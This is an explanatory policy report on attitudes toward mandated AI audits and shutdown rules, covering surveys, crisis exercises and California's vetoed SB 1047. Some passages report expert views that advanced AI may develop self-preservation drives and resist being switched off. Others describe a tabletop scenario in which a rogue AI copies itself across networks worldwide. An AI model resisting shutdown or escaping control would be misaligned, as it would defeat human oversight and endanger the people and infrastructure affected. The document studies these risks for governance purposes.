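Dana is $12 better off with the unaudited assistant, whatever the others do. If all ten million people choose it for the same reason, they end up with nothing, although each could have been $8 better off. The law gets them the $8 by taking away the cheaper choice.

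Real AI risks may make voluntary payment even less attractive. If a single unaudited model can cause the disaster, even a large majority of careful customers might barely reduce the danger.

Dana may come to resent the law she voted for. She sees the extra $12 on her bill every year but wouldn't see a disaster the law prevented. If the audit also delays a new model by three months, she may read about people abroad who already have it. If half the population didn't use AI, she could also fairly complain that those people get the same protection for free.

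Dana benefits from the audits whether or not she personally pays, whereas the passenger in the self-sacrificing car gains nothing from the rule when it applies to her. Opposition to the self-sacrificing car is therefore weak evidence that people would oppose audits. The more relevant similarity is that in both cases people may prefer others to bear the burden.

The personal benefit of avoiding a disaster could be very large. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, applies the same $10 million to a 1% risk of death from AI. Removing that risk would be worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones calculated this from a government figure and didn't ask people whether they would pay it. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would get $10 from the same calculation, so much of the disagreement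 about how much to spend on AI safety is probably about the size of the risk.

### Who bears the cost

An audit rarely endangers the person who accepts it. It takes money and time, which come first from the developer. Under the Illinois law, for example, the developer has to hire the auditor. The developer may then raise its prices, accept a lower profit or release fewer models. Customers might not notice these changes, or might not connect them to the audit, so an audit should provoke less resentment than a car that might kill its owner.

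This also means that poll questions about audits usually ask people to approve of a burden on someone else. A question about Dana's $12 would be a harder test of their support than Quinnipiac's question on safety standards, which mentioned slower development.

A shutdown procedure is more like the rule for cars, because using it could impose a sudden and serious loss on some people for everyone's safety. If a regulator stopped an AI system that a clinic relies on to read scans, the clinic would have to turn patients away that day. Those patients would be protected too, but they would lose far more than people who didn't need a scan. Compensation or a backup service could make such a rule easier to accept, much as a passenger might accept a riskier car if it had better airbags.

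### Would customers pay for safer AI?

The closest evidence about payment comes from an experiment on data leaks. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had 610 people use a simulated online shop. Participants could let an AI system personalise their shopping basket, which earned them more but carried a risk of losing money. For some, the loss came from the system leaking their data to an algorithm that used it to offer them a worse deal, while for the rest a lottery imposed the same loss without any leak.

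Participants then bid for a label that guaranteed safety from this loss in a second round. Each named the most she would pay and could buy the label only if her bid was high enough, a standard method that rewards honest bids. Someone who cared only about money should have bid about 15 coins, worth 30 cents. Participants bid 17.7 coins on average if they had used the AI system and 13.6 if they had not.

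Participants who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about three to four coins on average, while those who had lost the same amount in the lottery didn't. The leak seems to have bothered people beyond the money it cost them, and participants who faced a possible leak also reported stronger feelings of betrayal. A mandated audit might similarly gain support after an incident that feels like a breach of trust, though this experiment didn't test support for any law.

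The label protected only the person who bought it, so Dana's problem didn't arise. It was also perfectly reliable, which no real audit can be, so Erlei and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on how well such labels could work. The result is still evidence against the idea that people never pay for safety in AI products.

People appear less willing to pay when the benefit is shared. In *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price*, König, Wurster and Siewert (2021) used a conjoint experiment to study what more than 1,000 Germans valued in a personal AI assistant. Participants hardly cared about energy efficiency, which would mainly benefit other people and the climate. They did value explainability, which would help them directly, but even a minor cost offset its appeal. König and colleagues conclude that consumer demand will hardly produce AI that is both explainable and sustainable,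 and that regulation is needed.

The contrast between energy use and explanations fits the public-good account, but the two features differ in other ways. Participants may have thought a single assistant's electricity use was trivial, or doubted the claim that it was efficient. People who care little about energy use may also still care about preventing a disaster.

Other experiments have tested labels without asking anyone to pay:

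- Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people and found that labels showing an audit had taken place could increase trust in an AI system and willingness to use it, whether the stakes were high or low.
- De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found the same in three experiments. People who saw a system with a label also trusted systems without one less.
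- *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) found that a "trustworthy AI" label had no clear effect on whether people thought AI in cars would abuse its advantage over users.

If customers distrust unlabelled systems, a developer has a commercial reason to get an audit even without a law. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) sets out the conditions for this in discussing certificates for AI training data. Customers must be able to tell which developers are certified, some customers must care about the difference, and those who care must spend enough to cover the extra cost. An audit for bioweapons risk may fail the last condition, because even a customer who cares a lot gains almost nothing from her own purchase. It would also be bad if labels raised trust in systems that didn't warrant it.

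No published study appears to have asked people to pay for an audit of a powerful AI model, or varied whether an audit or a shutdown rule protects the respondent or only others. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who expected AI to affect them badly had a stronger preference for safety, but the proposals in their study didn't vary in who would be protected. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether support for audits falls when the respondent gains nothing. At most, the studies of cars and AI assistants suggest that a shared benefit raises people's approval of a measure more than their willingness to pay for it.

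Asking people about both personal and social risk may not be enough to separate the two. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), a survey of 1,354 Germans and a smaller group of AI experts, dropped one question, apparently about risk to society, because the answers correlated so closely with those on personal risk. People who think AI is dangerous for society may assume it is dangerous for them too.

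An experiment could separate them by changing only the victims. All respondents would read about an audit that adds $1 a month to the price of an AI assistant and catches a fault that lets criminals steal $50 from one person in a hundred. In one version the criminals steal from the assistant's own users, and in the other from people who have never used it. Respondents would say whether the law should require the audit, and then whether they would pay the extra dollar if it didn't. If support for the law were the same in both versions but fewer people would pay to protect strangers, that would be good evidence that people judge audits differently as citizens and as customers.

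## What AI specialists and public officials say about audits and shutdown

Unlike most people who answer polls about AI oversight, AI specialists may have to audit a system or design its off switch, and officials may have to order a shutdown and answer for the consequences. Both groups should know more than most voters about the practical difficulties, but they may also have employers or careers to protect.

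### What specialists wanted from AI companies in 2023

In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 51 of the 92 experts they had invited for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). The experts rated 50 statements about what companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind should do as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Ratings ranged from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree").

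Of the 51 respondents, 50 (98%) agreed that laboratories should commission third-party audits of powerful models before deploying them. Forty-three agreed strongly, seven agreed somewhat and one disagreed.

However, only 4.5% of the specialists' ratings expressed disagreement. All 50 statements recommended a practice, so the bias towards agreement would have raised all the averages, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised them further. The differences between statements are therefore more informative than the high scores. The table shows average ratings for the statements closest to audits, shutdown and state involvement.

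| Laboratories should... | All | Laboratory staff | Academics | Civil society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission outside audits of powerful models | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Report accidents and near misses to the state and other laboratories | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Have and practise an emergency plan | 1.65 | 1.68 | 1.82 | 1.36 |
| Pause development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.61 | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
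| Register large training runs with the state | 1.06 | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Notify the state before deploying a powerful model | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Let researchers from other laboratories examine a model before deployment | 0.72 | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Support was also weak, at 0.64, for a rule against deploying models much more capable than any existing model. Such a rule would stop a company from taking a big lead, even with a model that had passed every audit.

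Two of the statements come close to a shutdown procedure. The emergency plan, which 96% supported, "might include switching off systems", overriding their outputs or restricting access. The pause, which 92% supported, applies to development, so it wouldn't necessarily affect a model already in use. Under both measures, the developer would decide whether to stop a system and nobody outside the company would have the authority to do so, as with the pauses that OpenAI announced in 2026.

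### Did laboratory staff agree more than academics?

Schuett and colleagues report that laboratory staff agreed more than academics across the whole list, with averages of 1.54 and 1.16, but the averages they publish for each statement don't support this. Over all 50 statements, those averages are just over 1.4 for both groups. On the 30 statements that everyone had to answer, academics averaged about 1.6 and laboratory staff about 1.4.

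The researchers count 13 academics in one place and 11 in another, so they may have grouped people differently in the two calculations. But the two extra academics would have had to disagree with much of the list to bring the average down to 1.16. Only the researchers can settle this, because they withheld the data on respondents' workplaces to protect anonymity.

On individual statements, laboratory staff were less keen than academics on pausing development, registering training runs and notifying the state, but keener on letting researchers from rival laboratories examine their models. Perhaps they trusted fellow engineers more than officials, or doubted that any government office would know what to do with the information. Self-interest may also have played a part, since developers would lose the most from a pause. None of these differences was statistically significant in the researchers'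 test, and with 50 statements to compare, a few large differences could easily arise by chance.

The people from the laboratories were also not typical employees. The researchers chose experts with a record in AGI safety and governance, and they acknowledge that they probably favoured people they knew. A third of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named worked at Google DeepMind. People who work on safety have good reason to want audits, and colleagues responsible for launching products on time might have answered differently.

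### From "laboratories should" to "the law should require"

The 98% does not measure support for mandated audits, because a specialist can think that laboratories should commission audits and still oppose a law requiring them. She might expect a legal requirement to be clumsy or soon out of date, or fear that companies would do only the legal minimum. A company that commissions an audit also chooses its auditor, and a law could take that choice away.

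The responses to the statements about the state give some idea of how specialists would view a law, although none of the statements mentions legal force. Specialists strongly supported telling the state about accidents (1.72), but were much less supportive of telling it about a new model before release (0.90). So they were open to some state involvement. They may have worried that advance notice would become a need for permission, or they may not have known which office the statement meant. Schuett and colleagues suggest the second explanation for the similar statement on registering training runs, which didn't name the "appropriate state actor".

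AI researchers in general may support legal rules less than governance specialists do. In the May 2024 survey on AI with subjective experience, researchers were much less likely than the public to want governments to regulate such systems now. That question covered one unusual kind of AI, so the result is only weak evidence of researchers' views on legal rules in general.

### Would audits and forced halts work?

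In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical services, damage to democracy, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. They told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them.

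Depending on the risk, between 62% and 87% of the experts agreed that third-party audits before deployment would be effective. When they picked the ten measures that would work best together, almost two-thirds included these audits.

The survey also covered a measure much closer to a shutdown procedure than anything on the 2023 list. An outside body, such as a regulator, would set limits on a model's risk or capabilities, and companies would have to be ready to halt development and deployment immediately if a model crossed one. Between 51% and 78% of respondents thought this would be effective, and 97% considered it technically feasible. More respondents, between 70% and 91%, thought reporting safety incidents would be effective.

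These figures are lower than those from 2023, but the two surveys asked different questions. The earlier survey asked what laboratories should do, while this one asked what would reduce a particular risk. An expert may want every powerful model audited and still doubt that an audit would protect an election, so the lower figures don't show that specialists had turned against audits or pauses.

The assumptions also removed some of the main reasons for doubting a law. In their written comments, experts said that auditors lacked standard methods and needed independence and expertise, and some thought that audits alone couldn't deal with complex or long-term risks. Brundage and colleagues have since argued that nobody can yet carry out the most demanding kinds of audit. An expert who expects a law to produce hurried audits and an understaffed regulator could rate the ideal version highly but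 still oppose the actual bill.

People from industry made up 17% of the 303 experts invited but only 8% (six people) of those who answered. The study's first three authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. This may have made sceptics less inclined to take part, though it doesn't make the answers wrong.

### Can people always turn an AI off?

A shutdown procedure is only useful if the system can be stopped, and specialists disagree about whether it can. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning, and 35% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Because of the word "always", even someone who expects shutdown to work nearly every time should disagree with this statement.

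The answers reflected two broader views. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people control. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control. Of the whole sample, 51% expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The reasoning is that a system can hardly achieve any goal once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on.

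On a five-point scale, where 3 is neutral, academics averaged 2.9 on the turn-off statement, people in industry 2.7 and AI safety researchers 1.3. All the published averages for safety researchers are exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them answered. If so, an average of 1.3 means that none of them agreed with the statement.

People who wanted AGI soon leaned towards thinking they could turn AI off (3.4), while those who never wanted it leaned strongly towards thinking they couldn't (1.8). Someone who thinks AI can be turned off has less reason to hold back development. But excitement about AGI may also make people prefer to believe that it will be easy to control.

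Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves, 15% thought they could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

The safety researchers account for only a little of this gap. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out would raise the 15% to just over 20%. A more serious objection is that people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about how to supervise it. Field also gave respondents one of four short texts about AI, chosen at random, and their opinions hardly changed. Reading a few pages is not the same as studying the subject, but the result doesn't support the idea that information alone would change specialists' minds. Only about one in ten of the people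 Field contacted took part, so the survey may also have attracted those with strong views.

Field didn't ask about laws, and specialists who share either view could still disagree about shutdown procedures. A specialist who thinks AI is easy to turn off may consider a law unnecessary, or accept it because complying would be easy. One who expects advanced AI to resist being turned off may want the law but think it comes too late, and prefer limits on training dangerous systems.

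All three surveys came before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Asking people who understand the technology about Field's statement again would be a good test of whether a real incident changes their minds.

### Local officials in the United States

The largest of the surveys of officials covers people who run counties, towns and cities. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

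In the two years combined, 72% of officials thought that regulation to make sure AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair" would benefit the country, but only 52% said the same about bias audits of AI used in hiring. The other 48% were not all opposed to these audits, because officials could give a neutral answer. Few people would reject the general goal of safe and fair AI, so support for it is a poor guide to support for a specific method of checking AI in one area.

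Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%. The larger increase among Republicans could be due to chance.

Hatz and colleagues found no clear change in support for any specific policy, but their survey could have missed one. To keep the survey short, they showed each official only five of the 15 policies, so about 170 people a year judged each policy. With groups that small, a rise of less than about 10 points would be hard to tell from chance. Support for AI safety rules or bias audits may have grown too, though probably by less than the 18-point rise in support for regulation in general.

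In 2022, Republicans rated the rules on safe, robust and fair AI about 0.6 points lower on a five-point scale than otherwise similar Democrats did, and bias audits about 0.8 points lower. The gap was much larger, at 1.7 points, for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Joe Biden was president during both surveys, so the party gap may since have narrowed or reversed, as it did among the public in the Maryland surveys.

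The survey offers mixed evidence on whether fear drives support for oversight. The share of officials who expected AI to have a negative overall impact by 2100 rose from 35% to 55%, while support for regulation also rose. But their expectations about more specific effects, such as those on jobs and democracy, didn't clearly change. Fear also doesn't explain why Republicans wanted fewer rules than Democrats, because both parties expected similar effects from AI, and Republicans were slightly more pessimistic about its effects on health and quality of life. Officials' general views on what the government should do seem to matter more here than their feelings about AI.

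More than half of the officials said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Few will ever decide on a bill like the audit and shutdown bill that California's governor vetoed. Their answers are better evidence of how politicians react to an unfamiliar issue than of how they would vote after hearings and lobbying.

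### Members of the British Parliament

National legislators have more power over AI, but the evidence on their views is thinner. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which YouGov carried out, found that 23% of British members of parliament (MPs) felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. The news site DIGIT reports that 60% of the MPs put safety first in introducing AI, while 14% put innovation first. In the seven-country experiment, however, elite respondents preferred safety less strongly than other people did.

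The same survey found that 69% of the MPs who took part had no confidence in existing regulators to govern AI. The government's policy was to leave AI to those regulators, so an MP could support an audit law in principle but vote against one that gave the job to a body she considered unqualified. However, only about 100 MPs took part, and the 2024 general election replaced around half of the House of Commons.

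More recent evidence comes from what politicians have signed and proposed. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reports that many parliamentarians have signed a statement by the campaign group ControlAI. The group wants mandatory testing standards, international limits on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and an independent watchdog for AI in the public sector. A signature doesn't show which of these measures a politician cares about, and the watchdog would examine how public bodies use AI, not how companies develop it.

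The list of names also can't be read as a poll, because ControlAI sought supporters and those who declined don't appear on it. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that about three staff approached politicians and asked for their support. It also reports that in March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, to a cyber security bill. Proposing an amendment takes more commitment than signing a statement, but less than passing a law against the government's wishes.

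In September 2026, speakers at an event in Parliament called for licences for advanced AI, as Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*. A licence could be more intrusive than an audit, because a company without a licence may not operate.

The UK government has been more cautious. In April 2026, an MP or peer asked about the merits of requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied in writing that the UK believes "the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use". A hospital regulator, for example, would check AI that hospitals use. That approach suits a tool that reads scans better than a model that could be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. The phrase "vast majority" leaves open the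 possibility of special rules for the most dangerous systems.

### Officials in a simulated crisis

Crisis exercises put people in the position of those who would have to order a shutdown. Girven writes that researchers at RAND ran such exercises 52 times in a year, using nine scenarios about AGI. Each session lasted two hours, and the total of more than 1,400 player hours implies about 13 players per session. Policymakers took part alongside researchers, technologists and business leaders. The exercises can show which problems come up when people have to decide quickly, but the groups were too small to show how common an opinion is.

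RAND says participants in its series play a committee of the US National Security Council that must advise the president's government on how to respond. The scenario most relevant to shutdown is the "Robot Insurgency". A newsletter, *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12*, describes what appears to be this exercise. In it, cyberattacks cripple American infrastructure and kill dozens of people, and nobody knows whether to blame China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A week later, intelligence agencies conclude that the attacker is AI software that acts on its own and copies itself into systems around the world.

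The participants first had to work out who was responsible, because each suspect called for a different response. Once they learned that an AI was responsible, they had nobody to threaten or negotiate with. They turned from retaliation to containing the software and working with other countries, including rivals.

The newsletter reports that officials "struggled to envision shutting down compromised networks". This brief, second-hand account doesn't explain whether they lacked the technical means, the legal authority or the will. Any of these would be understandable, because the AI in this scenario no longer runs in one company's data centre, and stopping it means disconnecting networks that other people depend on. Cutting off an infected network might stop the software but also leave a hospital without its patient records.

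*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before such a crisis. These would make a shutdown easier to order, because better analysis lowers the risk of stopping the wrong system, backup systems reduce the harm a shutdown causes, and a plan can settle in advance who decides. The specialists in 2023 also wanted laboratories to practise an emergency plan.

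Governments face a different dilemma when they partly own the dangerous system. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks.

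FlowGPT's developer still controls the model and could switch it off. But a full shutdown would take the model away from lawful users, and ministers would have to admit that a project they had supported was helping criminals. They might prefer to block suspicious users or restrict what the model can do, the milder controls that the AI Policy Institute lists for deployed models. Ministers would therefore have a conflict of interest if a shutdown procedure left the decision to them.

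Officials may also have to act before they know whether the danger is real. In *Responding to the Unknown*, an exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference. Suppose a government gets ten such warnings and only one is genuine. Waiting for proof may mean acting too late on the genuine one, but if the government orders a shutdown every time, nine will look like expensive mistakes, and companies and users will press it to ignore the next warning.

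A law could make this choice easier by allowing a short stop on weak evidence and requiring much stronger evidence to extend it. None of the three specialist surveys asked about such a rule.

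## California's vetoed bill on audits and shutdown (SB 1047)

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have imposed mandatory audits and a shutdown duty on AI companies. Both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by retraining a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would rise only with inflation.

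Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping three things:

- the training of a covered model
- a covered model that a developer controls
- all copies and modified versions that a developer controls.

The bill would also have required the developer to describe in a written safety protocol when it would carry out a full shutdown, and to consider whether stopping the model could disrupt critical infrastructure.

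The law would therefore have guaranteed that a model could be stopped, but left most of the authority to stop it with the company, which would write its own conditions for doing so. An earlier version listed a full shutdown among the orders a court could make. Wiener removed that phrase in August, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The state's attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction, so a judge might have ordered a company to stop a model, but the bill no longer mentioned such an order.

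Starting in January 2026, the bill would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were meeting its safety duties, including the duty to be able to shut down their models. Auditors would have seen unredacted documents, and developers would have published a redacted version of the audit report.

Under the June version of the bill, developers would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model, starting in 2028 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The final version moved the start of audits to 2026 but was less strict, because a bad audit report alone would not have delayed a release.

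### The rival polls

Supporters and opponents of the bill both commissioned polls. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), according to The American Prospect. The AI Policy Institute, which favoured the bill, ran several polls, including its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned the poll reported in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024).

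In September, the institute agreed on its poll questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. It published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Poll in 2024 | What the question said the bill would do | Objections in the question | Support | Oppose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David Binder Research, May | Make companies test the most powerful AI before release and add "reasonable safeguards" against catastrophic harm | None | 77% | – |
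| AI Policy Institute, July | Require safety tests, and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they took too few precautions | Less innovation, red tape, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | 59% | 20% |
| Chamber of Commerce, August | Create an agency to "determine how AI models can be developed" and potentially fine small startups tens of millions of dollars | Companies, investment and jobs leaving | 28% | 46% |
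| Institute and Ball, September | Require safety protocols, audits and certified compliance, create a state board and allow lawsuits by the attorney general | More concentrated power in the AI industry, harm to open-source AI | 62% | 25% |

A dash marks a figure that the pollster's summary doesn't give.

The fairest comparison with the Chamber's result is another poll by the institute, which finished four days before the Chamber's began. *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* reports that 65% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Both pollsters interviewed about 1,000 people online. The Chamber's poll covered only likely voters, but so did the September poll, which found 62% support. Differences between the samples are therefore unlikely to explain much of the 37-point gap in August.

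The Chamber's question, by contrast, called the rules "burdensome" and the officials "state bureaucrats", and it gave no argument for the bill. Respondents had also just read an estimate that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs.

Some of these differences go beyond wording, because nothing in the question indicated that the bill was about safety, so respondents who knew nothing else about it had no reason to support it. The claim about small startups was also misleading. A first violation could cost a developer up to 10% of what it had spent on computing power to train the model, and a later one up to 30%. For a $100 million model, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, so fines of that size were possible, but only for a company that could afford such a model.

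The Chamber told The American Prospect that its question came directly from the bill's language. Wiener replied that the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that even young AI companies routinely spend more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was the total amount startups had raised, which is a poor measure of the cost of training one model.

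The Chamber's question mentioned local losses, such as jobs leaving the state, which polls on AI oversight rarely do. Those losses may have lowered support even among people who would have recognized the rest of the question as misleading. The Chamber didn't ask a version that mentioned the same losses but described the bill accurately, so nobody can tell how much they mattered.

Support in the institute's polls rose from 59% in July to 65% in August, but the share of respondents who were unsure fell from 22% to about 10%. Among those who took a side, support varied less, at 75% in July, 72% in August and 71% in September. The comparable figure in the Chamber's poll was 38%.

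The September result is the best evidence that the institute's wording hadn't inflated support, because Ball helped choose the objections and the balance of opinion hardly moved. But support looked weaker later in the same poll. After reading more arguments, 54% agreed more with the bill's supporters and 28% with its opponents. When the pollsters named prominent people on both sides, the figures were 48% and 33%. These questions asked which side people agreed with, so the change in question may explain part of the drop.

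### Shutdown was popular, and nobody polled audits alone

In July, the AI Policy Institute also asked voters about individual parts of the bill. 'Emergency shutdown capabilities' that would let developers disable copies of a model they held had the support of 73% of voters surveyed, and 6% opposed them. Fewer supported testing models for catastrophic capabilities (67%) or creating a new state division to oversee developers (53%). Among Republicans, shutdown was the most popular part of the bill, at 70%.

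Unlike the institute's 2026 question on an off switch, this item said who would control the switch. Giving control to the developer may help explain the Republican support, since only 36% of Republicans wanted the new oversight division. The word "emergency" probably helped too, because an emergency is a good reason to stop a model.

None of these polls included a separate question about the audit. The September question listed audits with safety protocols and certification, and it left out shutdown. The polls therefore can't show whether voters preferred the audit or the shutdown measure.

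### What a shutdown duty means when anyone can download the model

Some developers, such as Meta, publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. People often call these models open-source. The original developer cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer, which made the shutdown duty one of the most disputed parts of the bill.

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm …* (Li, 2024), arguing that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they thought someone could delete it. She warned that a "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community and make it harder to train students, who learn by studying open-source models. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance asked how a developer could shut down a model that a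 third party had downloaded, and wanted developers' duties limited to what they control.

Supporters replied that the bill already had this limit. In May, Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. In June, the Assembly committee likewise assured programmers that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

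The wording at the time was less clear than these assurances. The June definition covered modified versions and copies only if they were "controlled by a developer", but it didn't apply that limit to the covered model itself. Andreessen Horowitz concluded that a developer would have to be able to stop the original model wherever it ran. The committee's reading was at least as good, because the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the limit applied to it. The final text settled the argument by applying the limit to the model as well. Li's fear was therefore understandable when she published her article in early August, but the shutdown duty in the bill that reached Newsom would not have let anyone delete a downloaded model.

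Solving that problem left a gap. If a published model turned out to be dangerous, its developer could shut down its own copies, but other people's copies would keep running, as would any stolen ones. Developers would have had to report the theft or escape of a model's weights within 72 hours, but reporting it would not have shut down the copies.

Supporters' best answer is that the bill dealt with this danger before release. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A law can do little good after a developer publishes a model that nobody can recall.

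Opponents could respond that this puts all the pressure on the decision to publish a model. A letter on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats warned that large companies would share fewer models if they were liable for other people's misuse, which would hurt the small companies that depend on those models. A letter on Mozilla's website (2024) compared AI to a word processor, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

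The final bill addressed much of this objection. Developers had to take "reasonable care" rather than guarantee safety, and they weren't responsible for harm their model hadn't materially contributed to. Anyone who spent enough retraining a model would take over the duties for the new version. But no court had decided what reasonable care means for a model that strangers can modify, so a cautious company might still have kept its weights private. By August, this uncertainty about liability gave open-source developers a better argument against the bill than the kill switch did.

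One shutdown rule could still have affected downloaded models. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to be able to cut off a customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to stop any models that customer was running. The bill didn't say when cloud companies should use this ability. A small firm running a downloaded model on a few machines would have been unaffected.

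### Hackers, customers and auditors

Andreessen Horowitz also warned that hackers could exploit kill switches as easily as regulators could use them. That would have been a serious flaw if the bill had required developers to build a hidden command into the model itself, but it didn't. A company running a model in its own data centre could have complied by making sure it could stop the servers promptly.

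The duty would have required a written shutdown plan, checked by an auditor. This answer makes the duty sound almost pointless, since such a company can presumably turn off its servers anyway. But when a model is misbehaving and customers are complaining, it helps to have already decided what justifies stopping it.

The firm's concern about customers is harder to answer. Businesses that rely on a model could suddenly lose it if the attorney general obtained a shutdown order. The final bill required developers to consider critical infrastructure when carrying out a shutdown, but it had no provisions for ordinary customers or compensation.

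Andreessen Horowitz objected to the audits, arguing that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to apply and that competitors might obtain confidential reports through public records requests. The bill's final text exempted the reports from such requests. It also required the state to issue binding rules for auditors. These rules could have supplied some of the missing standards, but they worried another company.

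Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in a letter that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". But it feared that the state's rules could lead auditors to neglect the most important safety questions. It also noted that developers would have to undergo audits but could ignore the auditors' recommendations. It named auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable, so it didn't oppose them in principle.

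The letter contained no objection to the shutdown duty, which a company that keeps its weights private could have met with little effort. But Meta's policy manager told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the company was particularly concerned about open-source innovation. Each company seems to have worried most about the measure that would have placed the largest burden on it.

AI researchers also disagreed, and knowledge of the technology doesn't explain which side they took. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill. Li, Yann LeCun (Meta's chief scientist) and Andrew Ng (founder of Google Brain, Google's AI research group) opposed it. According to Fortune (2024), opponents argued that a law should regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. Newsom made much the same argument.

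### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) doesn't mention audits or shutdown. Newsom's main objection was to the bill's scope. He wrote that a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill was too broad, because it would impose strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not its use was risky.

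Supporters could answer that a developer can estimate a model's training cost in advance, but nobody knows how dangerous the model is before testing it. The threshold only determined which developers had to look for danger. But Newsom's concern about small models had merit, because the agency that could update the threshold had no power to lower the $100 million minimum. A cheap model designed for biology would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it became.

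He also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, meaning evidence of how its capabilities are developing, and he objected that this bill went ahead of that evidence. But he wrote in the same message that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He accepted that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California might need its own law.

Waiting for better evidence also has risks. In a 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that early measures may prove unnecessary, but that waiting could make it impossible to reduce the risk if AI suddenly improves. Newsom didn't explain in his veto message how much evidence would be enough.

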